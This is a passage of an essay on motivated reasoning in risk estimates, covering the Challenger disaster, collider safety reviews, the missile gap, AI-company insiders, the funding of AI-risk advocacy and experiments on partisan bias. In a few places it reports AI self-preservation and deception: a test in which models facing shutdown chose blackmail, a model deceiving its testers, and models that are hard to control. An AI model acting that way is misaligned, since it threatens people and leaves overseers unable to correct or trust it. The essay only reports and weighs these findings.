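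The rest of the model fits less well. Bénabou assumes that the project looked worthwhile before the bad news arrived. With a 90% chance of gaining 1, any loss above 9 makes it a bad bet from the start, and most people would rate the end of humanity as far worse than that. So the model describes people who at first thought the risk tiny, or who count only their own gains and losses. The model also requires other people's denial to do real harm. AI developers can harm one another by ignoring a danger, but the dentist's neighbours do her little harm by dismissing the same newspaper report.

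Bénabou expects denial in an organisation to spread mostly from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs if their manager ignores a warning, while an over-optimistic worker does the manager little harm. Workers therefore tend to adopt their manager's attitude to bad news, whether or not that attitude is realistic.

Bénabou knew of no formal study of such denial in a whole firm or market. Some of the best evidence he cites comes from the American housing crash. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. This suggests their confidence in the market was sincere, since they put their own savings into it. But they may have picked up that confidence from colleagues, not because they wanted it to be justified.

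### The odds of losing a space shuttle

On 28 January 1986, a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he noted that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

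The record of solid-fuel rockets should have worried NASA officials. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle did carry one, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

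Officials reasoned about the seals in much the same way. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. He saw the erosion as a warning that nobody understood what was happening, and said it could easily go deeper next time.

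The shuttle's later record shows that the higher risk estimate was closer. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

It is harder to say whether the managers' wishes produced their figure. At the end of the appendix, reproduced on the weblog Laboratorium (2003), Feynman considers whether the managers were trying to protect NASA's funding, which would be salesmanship, or "sincerely believed" what they said because they hardly communicated with their engineers, which could be ignorance.

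The failure estimates for the shuttle's main engines suggest that ignorance alone doesn't explain why some were so low. An independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engine very well, yet their figure was about thirty times lower than Marshall's. The consultant, who had the least to defend, gave the highest estimate, though four estimates can't prove much.

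### The collider reviews

The physicists who reviewed particle colliders were almost certainly right that the machines were safe, but they overstated the strength of some of their arguments. In 1999 some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might produce a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. One group of physicists reviewed the danger for Brookhaven, and another did so at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

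In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the law professor Eric Johnson recounts that the Brookhaven group considered a disaster "firmly excluded" by theory and added that observations could "decisively rule out" dangerous strangelets. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to how both groups had described their own numbers. The CERN group had calculated that ten years of experiments carried a risk of less than 2 in 100 million, and added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a risk just under the group's limit, there would be a 63% chance of destroying the Earth at some point.

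The Brookhaven group calculated a limit of 1 in 10,000 under one set of assumptions and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they recalculated the limit as 1 in 100,000, removed the reassuring phrases and declined to decide what limit would be acceptable. Even the new limit, multiplied by the world's population at the time, allows for an average of 60,000 deaths. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be below about one in a million billion per year to be consistent with the rules on radiation hazards.

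As Kent stressed, these figures were upper limits, and the real risk could be far lower or zero. The Brookhaven group thought the theoretical arguments alone were enough. Kent accepted that this might be defensible, but the public had heard a different argument, and he understood that the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

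In 2005, after the collider had been running for about five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw. The Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody could be alive to observe anything else. After allowing for this, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, treats this as a demonstrated flaw in an argument that had been pivotal to the safety case.

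CERN published a further review in 2008, before it started its own much more powerful Large Hadron Collider. Four of the five reviewers were on its staff. They wrote that cosmic rays striking the Earth alone had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's research programmes. Critics had objected that a dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay. The reviewers replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop such particles, and these stars have survived too.

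Johnson objects more to who judges the physics than to the physics itself, because American law largely leaves government agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough. Kent similarly wanted experts with no stake in the experiments to help assess the risk. The errors he listed all made the danger look smaller, as one would expect if the reviewers wanted the collider to go ahead. But he was looking for errors of that kind, and he attributed the worst of them to confusion.

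Ordinary professional habits may also have contributed. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent observes that researchers often decide an idea isn't worth pursuing if it has at best a 1% chance of being right. That saves time in everyday research, but a 1% chance of error is alarmingly high in a review of whether an experiment could destroy the Earth.

### Scientists who avoid drama

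Such habits can lower an estimate even if nobody wants it to be low. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed how past forecasts of climate change had turned out. They found that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, had underpredicted several important effects of warming and overpredicted less often. The reviewers called this "erring on the side of least drama".

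They suggest that the cause is scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who values these may demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one. In 2007, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that it could not yet estimate how fast the ice sheets might slide into the sea, so it left any future speeding-up out of its main forecast. This amounted to assuming that the effect was zero, even though leaving out what one can't calculate feels neutral. The forecast was that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The panel's next report included an estimate of the effect, and the range rose to 26 to 82 centimetres.

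Brysse and her colleagues discuss selected cases, so their work doesn't show how often this happens. Professional caution can also be hard to tell apart from the fear of looking foolish, especially when critics are ready to accuse scientists of alarmism. Caution differs from a wish for low risk in that a cautious scientist should be just as reluctant to accept dramatic good news. If a reviewer demands extraordinary evidence that AI could end civilisation but readily accepts that it will cure every disease, caution can't be the whole explanation.

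### Inside the AI companies

AI companies pay their employees partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic has since gone public, so its employees' shares also have a market price.

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considered what companies might do to protect such wealth. Superintelligence is AI that is much smarter than people, and many experts doubted that anyone would build it or that it would be dangerous. Baum thought most of this doubt was honest, but he saw a strong motive for AI companies to promote it, as tobacco and other industries had promoted doubt about the harm their products did. He expected this tactic to work well because the subject is uncertain and companies would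 already have plenty of sceptics to quote.

A company that promotes doubt on purpose is not engaging in motivated reasoning, and the sceptics it promotes may be unbiased. The public would hear from them more often than from others, which is a selection effect. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect so far, since leaders of the main AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers.

Many of their employees seem to be worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the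 companies to stop training new models. If owning shares reliably made people dismiss the danger, such employees should be rare.

Mills does not say what share of employees think this, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Employees who work on the models also see test results, so they may be realistic about the next model but still too hopeful about the long run.

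They may also have less to lose from their conclusion than it appears. According to Mills, staff were debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use, and some thought the companies could still sell products based on them. An engineer who decides that a model is too dangerous to release could then keep her job and much of the value of her shares. She would put both at risk if she decided that nobody should train such models, and the insiders disagreed about whether anyone should. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

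The employees' account also fits poorly with Bénabou's prediction that denial spreads from leaders to staff. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. If the employees are right, they have not adopted their leaders' attitude. The difference could be because executives usually have more money at stake, or because they see less of the daily test results.

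## Why an evaluator may want the risk to be large

The employees who told Mills that their companies' models were too dangerous to release could lose money if others came to agree with them. They might also gain something, because if the danger is real, they are among the few people who can do anything about it and their work matters more than almost anyone else's.

Someone who has worried about existential risk for years may want to have been right to worry, even if, like almost everyone, she doesn't want humanity to die out. An alarming test result or a gloomy survey can satisfy that wish without a catastrophe, so she is likely to scrutinize such evidence too little.

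### Importance, income and friends

The wish to matter is hard to notice because it feels like conscience. A woman who had thought of working on AI safety described this wish in an online post about why she changed her mind. Her skills in mathematics and computer science already brought her money, respect and work she enjoyed. She lacked only "cosmic significance", which the existential-risk movement offered because her work might decide whether the universe ended up lifeless or full of happiness.

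She also described two biases that did not come from anything she wanted. The phrase "self-driving car" had made her imagine a driver with good intentions, whereas calling the same machine a "pre-driven car" made her think of rules somebody had written in advance. And because people usually write probabilities as percentages, giving a risk thirty zeros after the decimal point seemed absurd, even if the risk was that small. She decided that these three biases had produced most of her belief.

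Her post is frank, but someone who has changed her mind also has a reason to see her old view as biased and her new one as clear thinking. She then suggested that the chance of AI safety work being effective might be below one in 10⁵⁰, a much bolder claim than the one she gave up. She called her argument for it very rough.

A researcher with a grant to study AI risk has a financial reason to believe the danger is real, but not to believe it is as large as possible. If doom were certain, nobody would have a reason to pay her to prevent it. The most comfortable belief for her is that the danger is serious and that research like hers can reduce it. Her income might therefore explain why she says 10% when the evidence supports 1%, but it would be a poor explanation of why a colleague says 95%.

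Many people also worry about AI risk without being paid to. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Most of these researchers would keep their jobs if the danger turned out not to be real. The survey may overstate how common the worry is if worried researchers were more willing to fill it in.

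Loyalty pulls an evaluator towards whatever her friends believe. If she met most of them through work on AI risk, a low estimate may make her seem naive, or make them wonder whether she is about to leave. But if most of the group says 10%, she would also fit in poorly by saying 60%. If she took a job with a team that builds AI, the same wish to fit in could lower her estimate.

Predictions are harder to retract when they were made in public. The charity researcher who has told donors that the chance of catastrophe is 50% can avoid a retraction by moving the date, counting a minor accident as a near miss, or deciding that her warning prevented the disaster. Warnings sometimes do prevent disasters, which makes the last explanation tempting. Programmers spent years correcting software that might have failed when the year 2000 began. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether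 the repairs worked or the danger had always been small.

Harsh judgement also brings prestige. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile had people read excerpts from favourable and unfavourable real book reviews. They rated the unfavourable reviewers as more intelligent and more expert, though less likeable, even when independent judges had thought the favourable review was better. An evaluator who harshly criticises a company's safety report may likewise look cleverer than one who finds it sound. She could earn the same admiration by criticising an argument that AI will kill everyone, so this motive raises her estimate of the risk only when the document she is judging is reassuring.

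### The pull of the apocalypse

People have been telling stories about the end of the world for thousands of years, and modern forecasts can share their appeal. The sociologist James Hughes wrote about this in *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in the same 2008 volume as Yudkowsky's. Millennialism originally meant the Christian belief that Christ would return and reign for a thousand years. Some believers expected the world to get worse until he came, while others thought people had to build a better world first. Hughes found secular versions of both attitudes, including in the hope for a "Singularity", when machines smarter than people would transform everything.

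He believed this way of thinking could make people too sure of paradise or doom. It could also persuade them that a small group had a special part to play, or that nothing anyone did would matter. He thought scientists and rationalists were prone to it too, but that it could also do good by pushing slow institutions to deal with a real danger. He recommended learning its history and looking for signs of it, even in ideas that seem purely scientific.

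Such stories appeal partly because they turn scattered events into a plot and place the audience at its climax. A forecast that AI will cause forty separate problems of different sizes does neither. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video that Drew Spartz, an AI safety filmmaker, made about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted that it might blackmail someone to prevent it. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper.

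The research behind that video was more qualified than the video's title. Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026) points out that two models chose blackmail in 96% of runs, but only after the researchers had blocked nearly every legitimate way out. When the models faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict with the company's goals, the rate was zero. A viewer who hears only the 96% figure will think such behaviour more common than it is. The zero rate makes the experiment more informative, because it indicates that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail, but somebody who hears only that the set-up was artificial may miss this.

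A warning about a real danger of extinction would sound apocalyptic, so critics who dismiss warnings about AI because they sound like religion could be dismissing true ones. Scientists who said in 1945 that a few bombs could burn whole cities sounded apocalyptic, and they were right. If true and false warnings are about equally likely to resemble a religious prophecy, the resemblance has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't change anyone's credence much. It is a better reason to distrust a warning's popularity as evidence for it, since a story can spread because people enjoy it.

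### Acting on a risk and reporting it

Worried people may also feel a moral duty to exaggerate. If ignoring a real danger could kill billions of people, while a false alarm would only waste some money and cause embarrassment, it can seem irresponsible to say "2%" when "20%" would prompt more action. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict in the magazine *Discover* in 1989. He said that to win public support, scientists had to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts, so each had to find a balance between being effective and being honest. He added that he hoped this meant being both, and later complained that critics left out that sentence when they quoted him.

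Someone under this pressure may stop asking whether 20% is the best estimate and start asking whether she can rule it out. With so little evidence, she usually can't, so she reports 20% in good faith.

Evolution may have given people a similar leaning. The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle develop this idea, called error management theory, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). A false alarm over burnt toast wastes a minute, but a missed fire may kill someone, so a good smoke alarm goes off more often than there are fires. They argue that where one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful than another, natural selection favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. People hear an approaching sound as closer than it is, for example, which gives them extra time to get out of the way.

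By the same reasoning, people should be overconfident where trying and failing does little harm, hence the "optimist" in the title. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect exaggerated fear of new technology. Our ancestors also can't have adapted to the risk of human extinction by experiencing it.

Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson raised a further difficulty in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010): cautious behaviour doesn't require a mistaken belief. A walker can jump away from a curved stick while knowing that it is probably not a snake. The jump protects her just as well as if she were sure it was one.

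An evaluator can separate the two in the same way. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, its probability is 2%, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs 1 unit. The expected costs are:

- Do nothing: 2% × 1,000 = 20
- Take the precaution: 1

The precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, so an estimate of 2% already justifies it without being raised to 20%. The higher figure does harm when somebody proposes a different precaution that costs 100. This is five times the expected loss it would prevent at 2%, but at 20% the expected loss appears to be 200, and officials would wrongly buy it. They already allowed for the size of the disaster when they multiplied the probability by 1,000, so inflating the probability makes them count the size twice.

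An advocate might reply that officials treat a 2% risk as zero instead of multiplying it by the size of the loss. That may well be true of some officials, but she could tell them that 2% is frightening when the loss is this large. If she inflates the figure and they find out, they will start discounting other people's figures too, including the honest ones.

### The missile gap

Americans who estimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s had strong reasons not to miss a real threat, and some also had budgets to defend. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and two months later it launched the first satellite. Many Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

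A history by the CIA (1975) dates the intelligence agencies' dispute over the size of the Soviet programme to the estimates of late 1959. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a top-secret memorandum from May 1961, lists what each side had forecast the year before. These are the *Briefing Notes* (1961) figures for Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

| Forecast by | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
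|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The Air Force flew the long-range bombers and controlled the land-based ICBMs, so a large Soviet force gave it a strong argument for buying more of both. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same money. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, accuses the services of using the scare to enlarge the defence budget, and calls the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, the worst offender. In November 1959 Walsh had predicted 640 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1963. The same account credits General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile development, with staying out of the scare, although he had as much to gain from it as anyone.

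American satellites photographed several Soviet sites from the summer of 1961. That September, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 was therefore at least twice too high, and the Air Force's 200 was at least eight times too high. The gap was in the United States' favor. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, apart from launchers at its test range, the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers at one complex.

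The services' budgets could have explained the opposite ranking as well as they seem to explain the real one, in which the Air Force's figure was the highest and the Army's and Navy's the lowest. A large Soviet force would also have helped the Navy, which was building submarines whose missiles could survive a surprise attack, and the Army, which wanted money for a defence against missiles. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast for 1961 was much closer to the Air Force's than to the truth. The Air Force's budget might explain why it said 200 when the CIA said 150, but not the error they shared.

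Lack of evidence probably explains more of that error. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* that analysts had a lot of territory to search and the U-2 spy plane could not cover enough of it. He also remembered that the services' figures had differed less at first.

Analysts received one early warning that their estimates were too high. In April 1960, according to a history released by the Defense Department, a group with members from the three services and the intelligence agencies reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. The official estimate at the time was 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year. Analysts could reasonably answer that the group might have missed some sites, and in its next forecast the CIA still expected 150 missiles to be in place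 a year later. Even in 1961, analysts were slow to change their estimates in response to new evidence. Weapons and Warfare attributes this partly to how badly the evidence clashed with what they expected. This is confirmation bias, and it would have affected even people with no budget to protect.

In response to the alarm, the United States built up a large lead in missiles, and some historians think this was one reason the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962. If they are right, a precaution against nuclear war helped make one more likely. Calculations like the one above can easily leave out this kind of harm.

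### Paying for warnings

Philanthropists pay for much of the research and advocacy on AI risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, found that a few donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. That is a lot for a small field, though OpenAI's employees received more than six times as much in a single sale of their shares.

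Some of the money comes from governments and AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a £27 million research programme on keeping AI under human control, backed by Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others. Two donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, have also invested in Anthropic. In Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), a critic cites these investments as a sign that the warnings serve the companies. Critics often make this charge by saying that talk of doom is good marketing. Both donors say they invested to help steer the company. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. A researcher who depends on such funders may therefore want the danger to be large and the remedy to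 be mild.

More recently, advocates have begun paying people to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, had funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. According to Huxiu, it also announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million. Petr Lebedev, who makes science videos, discloses "35k" from the institute and "120k" for three videos promoting courses from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. He also warns his donors that chasing a bigger audience would make his channel less serious.

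The other side also pays people to promote its views. Huxiu reports that Build American AI, a group that opposes strict regulation, offered creators $5,000 per video, and that the political fund behind it claims more than $140 million in donations and pledges. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identifies more than 80 people who were probably paid to share articles, and most of them did not disclose it. The articles were mostly pro-industry, and some attacked "AI doomers".

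The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large YouTube following, drew wider attention to these payments in a video on 5 September 2026. According to Huxiu, a lobbying group that would not name its funder offered her a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. The group had already written the script, which specified the papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused, and told her viewers that people were also paying for the opposite message.

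The physicist who blogs as 4gravitons (2026) partly defends the funders in *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"*, and takes them to be effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Foundations have long paid for educational television on subjects they care about, and some video makers are teachers in the same sense. The blogger thinks the offer would have been reasonable for such video makers and was a mistake only because Hossenfelder's audience follows her for her own judgement.

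That defence works if the funders offered money for a topic and left the content to her, but not if they sent a finished script with instructions to look afraid, because a good teacher decides for herself whether what she teaches is true. Huxiu notes that the offer left no further money trail, so we have only Hossenfelder's word for the details.

Reading out a script one doesn't believe is not motivated reasoning, but a presenter who makes videos about AI risk every week may come to believe what she says, as the debaters came to believe in the sides they had drawn at random. The effect could be stronger for a creator with a small grant and a sense of mission than for one who knows she made the video for $5,000, just as the children under a mild threat had more need to persuade themselves that they didn't want the toy. Presenters aren't always persuaded. Hank Green, whose science channel ran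 a video sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he still leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

### Worriers who would like to be wrong

Many people who warn about AI are fond of technology and would be delighted to be proved wrong. A guest on the podcast *The AI Doomers* explains that the worriers and those who want to speed AI up have a common origin. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000 to help bring about superintelligent AI, and only later concluded that it would probably be disastrous. People with this background often expect that AI under good control would cure diseases and perhaps save their own parents from dying. When they argue against building such AI, they have to give up that hope or at least postpone it.

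This is a strong motive for finding the risk small, but it doesn't cancel all the others. A person who thinks AI will bring either paradise or extinction can believe she lives at the most important moment in history either way. She could stop fearing extinction and keep that sense of importance, but she would lose it if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Her hopes may therefore make her too easily persuaded that AI can be made safe, and her wish to matter may make her too skeptical of arguments that it will never be very powerful.

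Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives, had mixed incentives of another kind. Huxiu reports that he left two months before his first share options were due, so he can hardly have done it for money. But his resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, although he said he had not expected it to spread so far.

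People who examine their own motives disagree about which are stronger. One person in the AI-risk debate, who has spent years studying cognitive bias, admits to loyalty and a desire to be proven right, but feels a "huge temptation" to overrate arguments for safety and finally say "let's build it". By this account, most worriers are pulled more strongly towards a low estimate. The woman who wrote about cosmic significance had felt more strongly pulled towards a high one.

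## Whether motives or honest differences explain the disagreement

Each side can point to the other's motives, such as sceptics' shares and reputations or worriers' grants and friends, and both may be right that these motives exist. But people who start from different beliefs or trust different sources would disagree about existential risk even if none of them wanted a particular answer. To show that a motive has affected someone's estimate, we need to find a pattern in their reasoning that honest disagreement wouldn't also produce, which is difficult.

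### Two readers nobody can tell apart

Suppose an engineer at an AI company would put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, if she had no stake in the answer. Because she wants a low figure, she judges the odds to be a third of that, 1 to 27, and sincerely says 3.6%. A historian with no stake also says 3.6%, because she has read about many once-feared technologies that turned out fine.

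Both then read that a model deceived its testers, and they give this report a likelihood ratio of 3. Their odds rise to 1 to 9, or 10%. A month later, a reassuring result with a likelihood ratio of one half lowers their odds to 1 to 18, or about 5%. Their answers will match however many reports they read, so nobody could tell from the answers which of them has a motive.

The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. For anyone who wants both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer, there is a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no such wish and a different prior who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. It is easiest to see why if we take the logarithm of the odds, because updating then becomes addition:

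new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio + push from the wish

The engineer's push is minus the logarithm of 3. The order of addition doesn't change the total, so we can add the push to her starting point instead, which makes her starting point the same as the historian's.

This version of the argument assumes that the engineer's wish concerns the conclusion itself, and so shifts her odds by the same factor whatever she reads. It also assumes that she otherwise weighs evidence correctly, and that we can't observe the prior she would have had without the wish. Asking her for that prior doesn't help, since the wish may already have lowered the figure she reports.

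If her wish instead made her discount each alarming report, she would fall further behind the historian every time, and we could in principle detect the bias. But we would need to know how much weight each report deserves, and Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that the correct weight is seldom known for real information. A historian who honestly thought such reports unreliable would fall behind in the same way.

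Little's result doesn't clear the engineer of bias either. Her defenders could use it to show that an unbiased person with a low prior would have answered exactly as she did, but that would not be evidence that she is unbiased.

A wish that shifts only a person's starting point does limited damage where evidence is plentiful, because people with different motives will eventually converge if they keep receiving the same information. One report with a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough to cancel the shift in the engineer's starting point. On most subjects she would soon see several such reports, but evidence that strong is scarce for human extinction, so her starting point can determine her answer for decades.

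### Whom to believe

Honest people also differ in which sources they trust. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed the research and concluded that it fits two explanations equally well. The popular one is that Republicans reject evidence they dislike. The other is that people try to form accurate beliefs but differ in what they consider credible evidence.

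A person's prior can even lead them to distrust a source. Suppose a panel announces that some danger is serious. Two readers each think there is a 70% chance that the panel is competent. A competent panel would be right nine times out of ten, and an incompetent one half the time. Before the announcement, one reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, and the other thinks there is a 95% chance. If both follow Bayes' theorem, the first reader's estimate of the chance that the panel is competent falls to about 40%, and the second's rises to about 80%.

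The first reader distrusts the panel because she thinks a panel is more likely to be bad if it contradicts most of what she knows. This seems like an attack motivated by dislike of the panel's conclusion, but she has taken that conclusion into account, raising her credence in the danger from 5% to about 16%.

*Reasoning about climate change*, a study of how people judge climate arguments, treats prior beliefs as essential to any test of motivated reasoning. If a link between people's politics and their judgements disappears once researchers allow for what those people already believed, the study doesn't count the link as positive evidence of motivated reasoning. This doesn't rule out a motive, though, because people's politics may have shaped their earlier beliefs.

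### Experiments that try to isolate the wish

Researchers can get around this problem by using evidence whose correct weight they know. Michael Thaler did this in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). He asked people for their median guess at a number, a figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. He then gave them a message saying the answer was higher or lower than their guess, and asked whether the message came from a reliable source or a false one.

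Whatever her prior was, someone who has just given her median thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely, so neither message should change her opinion of the source. But Little and Nunnari report that Thaler's participants tended to trust a message more if it moved them towards the answer they wanted. They also cite an experiment in which people made basic addition mistakes when the wrong total led to a more pleasant belief.

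Nobody can run Thaler's test on human extinction itself, because there is no answer against which to judge the messages right or wrong. A researcher could run it on facts that bear on the question, such as how often a certain model deceived its testers, but she would learn only how people handle those facts.

Another approach is to have people judge a study before they know what it found. In Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024), some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study without knowing whether its results suited their side, while others already knew. The first group's ratings served as an impartial benchmark for the second group's. Across four experiments with 4,010 people, those who knew the results gave biased ratings.

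The benchmark shows that knowing the results changed people's ratings, but the reader who distrusted the panel would also have changed hers, even if she had no preference about the results. So Celniker and Ditto measured people's preferences and prior beliefs separately. Celniker's dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), for instance, measures both support for a policy and beliefs about whether it works, since someone can favour a policy while doubting its effects. Celniker and Ditto found that preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings independently.

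This is better evidence of a motive than a simple gap between two political camps, but it still depends on how well a few survey questions measure people's prior beliefs. If they measure them only roughly, some of the effect of those beliefs will look like an effect of preference.

Democrats and Republicans know different things, which makes it hard to tell bias from knowledge. To avoid this difficulty, Tyler Hubeny, Lea Nahon and Bertram Gawronski randomly gave people a new loyalty in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a phony personality test that put them in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true, such as that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

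In two experiments with 1,411 participants in total, the researchers measured how well people could tell true statements from false ones and, separately, how readily they accepted statements in general. Participants accepted statements favorable to their own team more readily than statements favorable to the other team. The teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand, so prior knowledge can't explain this.

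The participants had nothing to lose if Greece had more prizewinners, so it is striking that such a weak loyalty had any effect. An evaluator's loyalty to colleagues of ten years is presumably stronger. But she knows far more about AI than most people know about Spanish Nobel prizes, and she may have to defend her answer to people who know as much as she does. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how large the effect would be in her case.

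Little and Nunnari tried a subtler method with real political information. An unbiased person should end up with the same belief whichever of two facts she learns first. But if one fact gives her a motive, it can influence how she reads the other only when she learns the motivating fact first.

Researchers showed 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans six real ballot proposals, including one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as having either party's backing. Some participants learned who backed the proposal before reading a reason for or against it, while others read the reason first.

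The order made no detectable difference. Yet the same participants rated reasons that agreed with their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their own party's endorsement moved them more than twice as much as a good reason did. Researchers have often read such patterns as signs of motivated reasoning, but people who sincerely think their party tends to support better policies would produce them too. The same doubt applies to Taber and Lodge's experiment on gun control.

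In a second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal, and this time it mattered whether they learned their side before or after reading the information. People assigned to argue for the proposal were more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it, by about 7% if they learned their side after reading and nearly 12% if they knew it from the start. About half of that larger gap seems to have arisen during the reading, although the researchers had not specified that test in advance.

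The debaters who came to believe in their assigned sides showed that arguing can change a person's mind. These results show that it can do so by changing how she reads. Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If the same is true in the debate over AI, the people most prone to it are those who argue about AI professionally, whichever side they are on.

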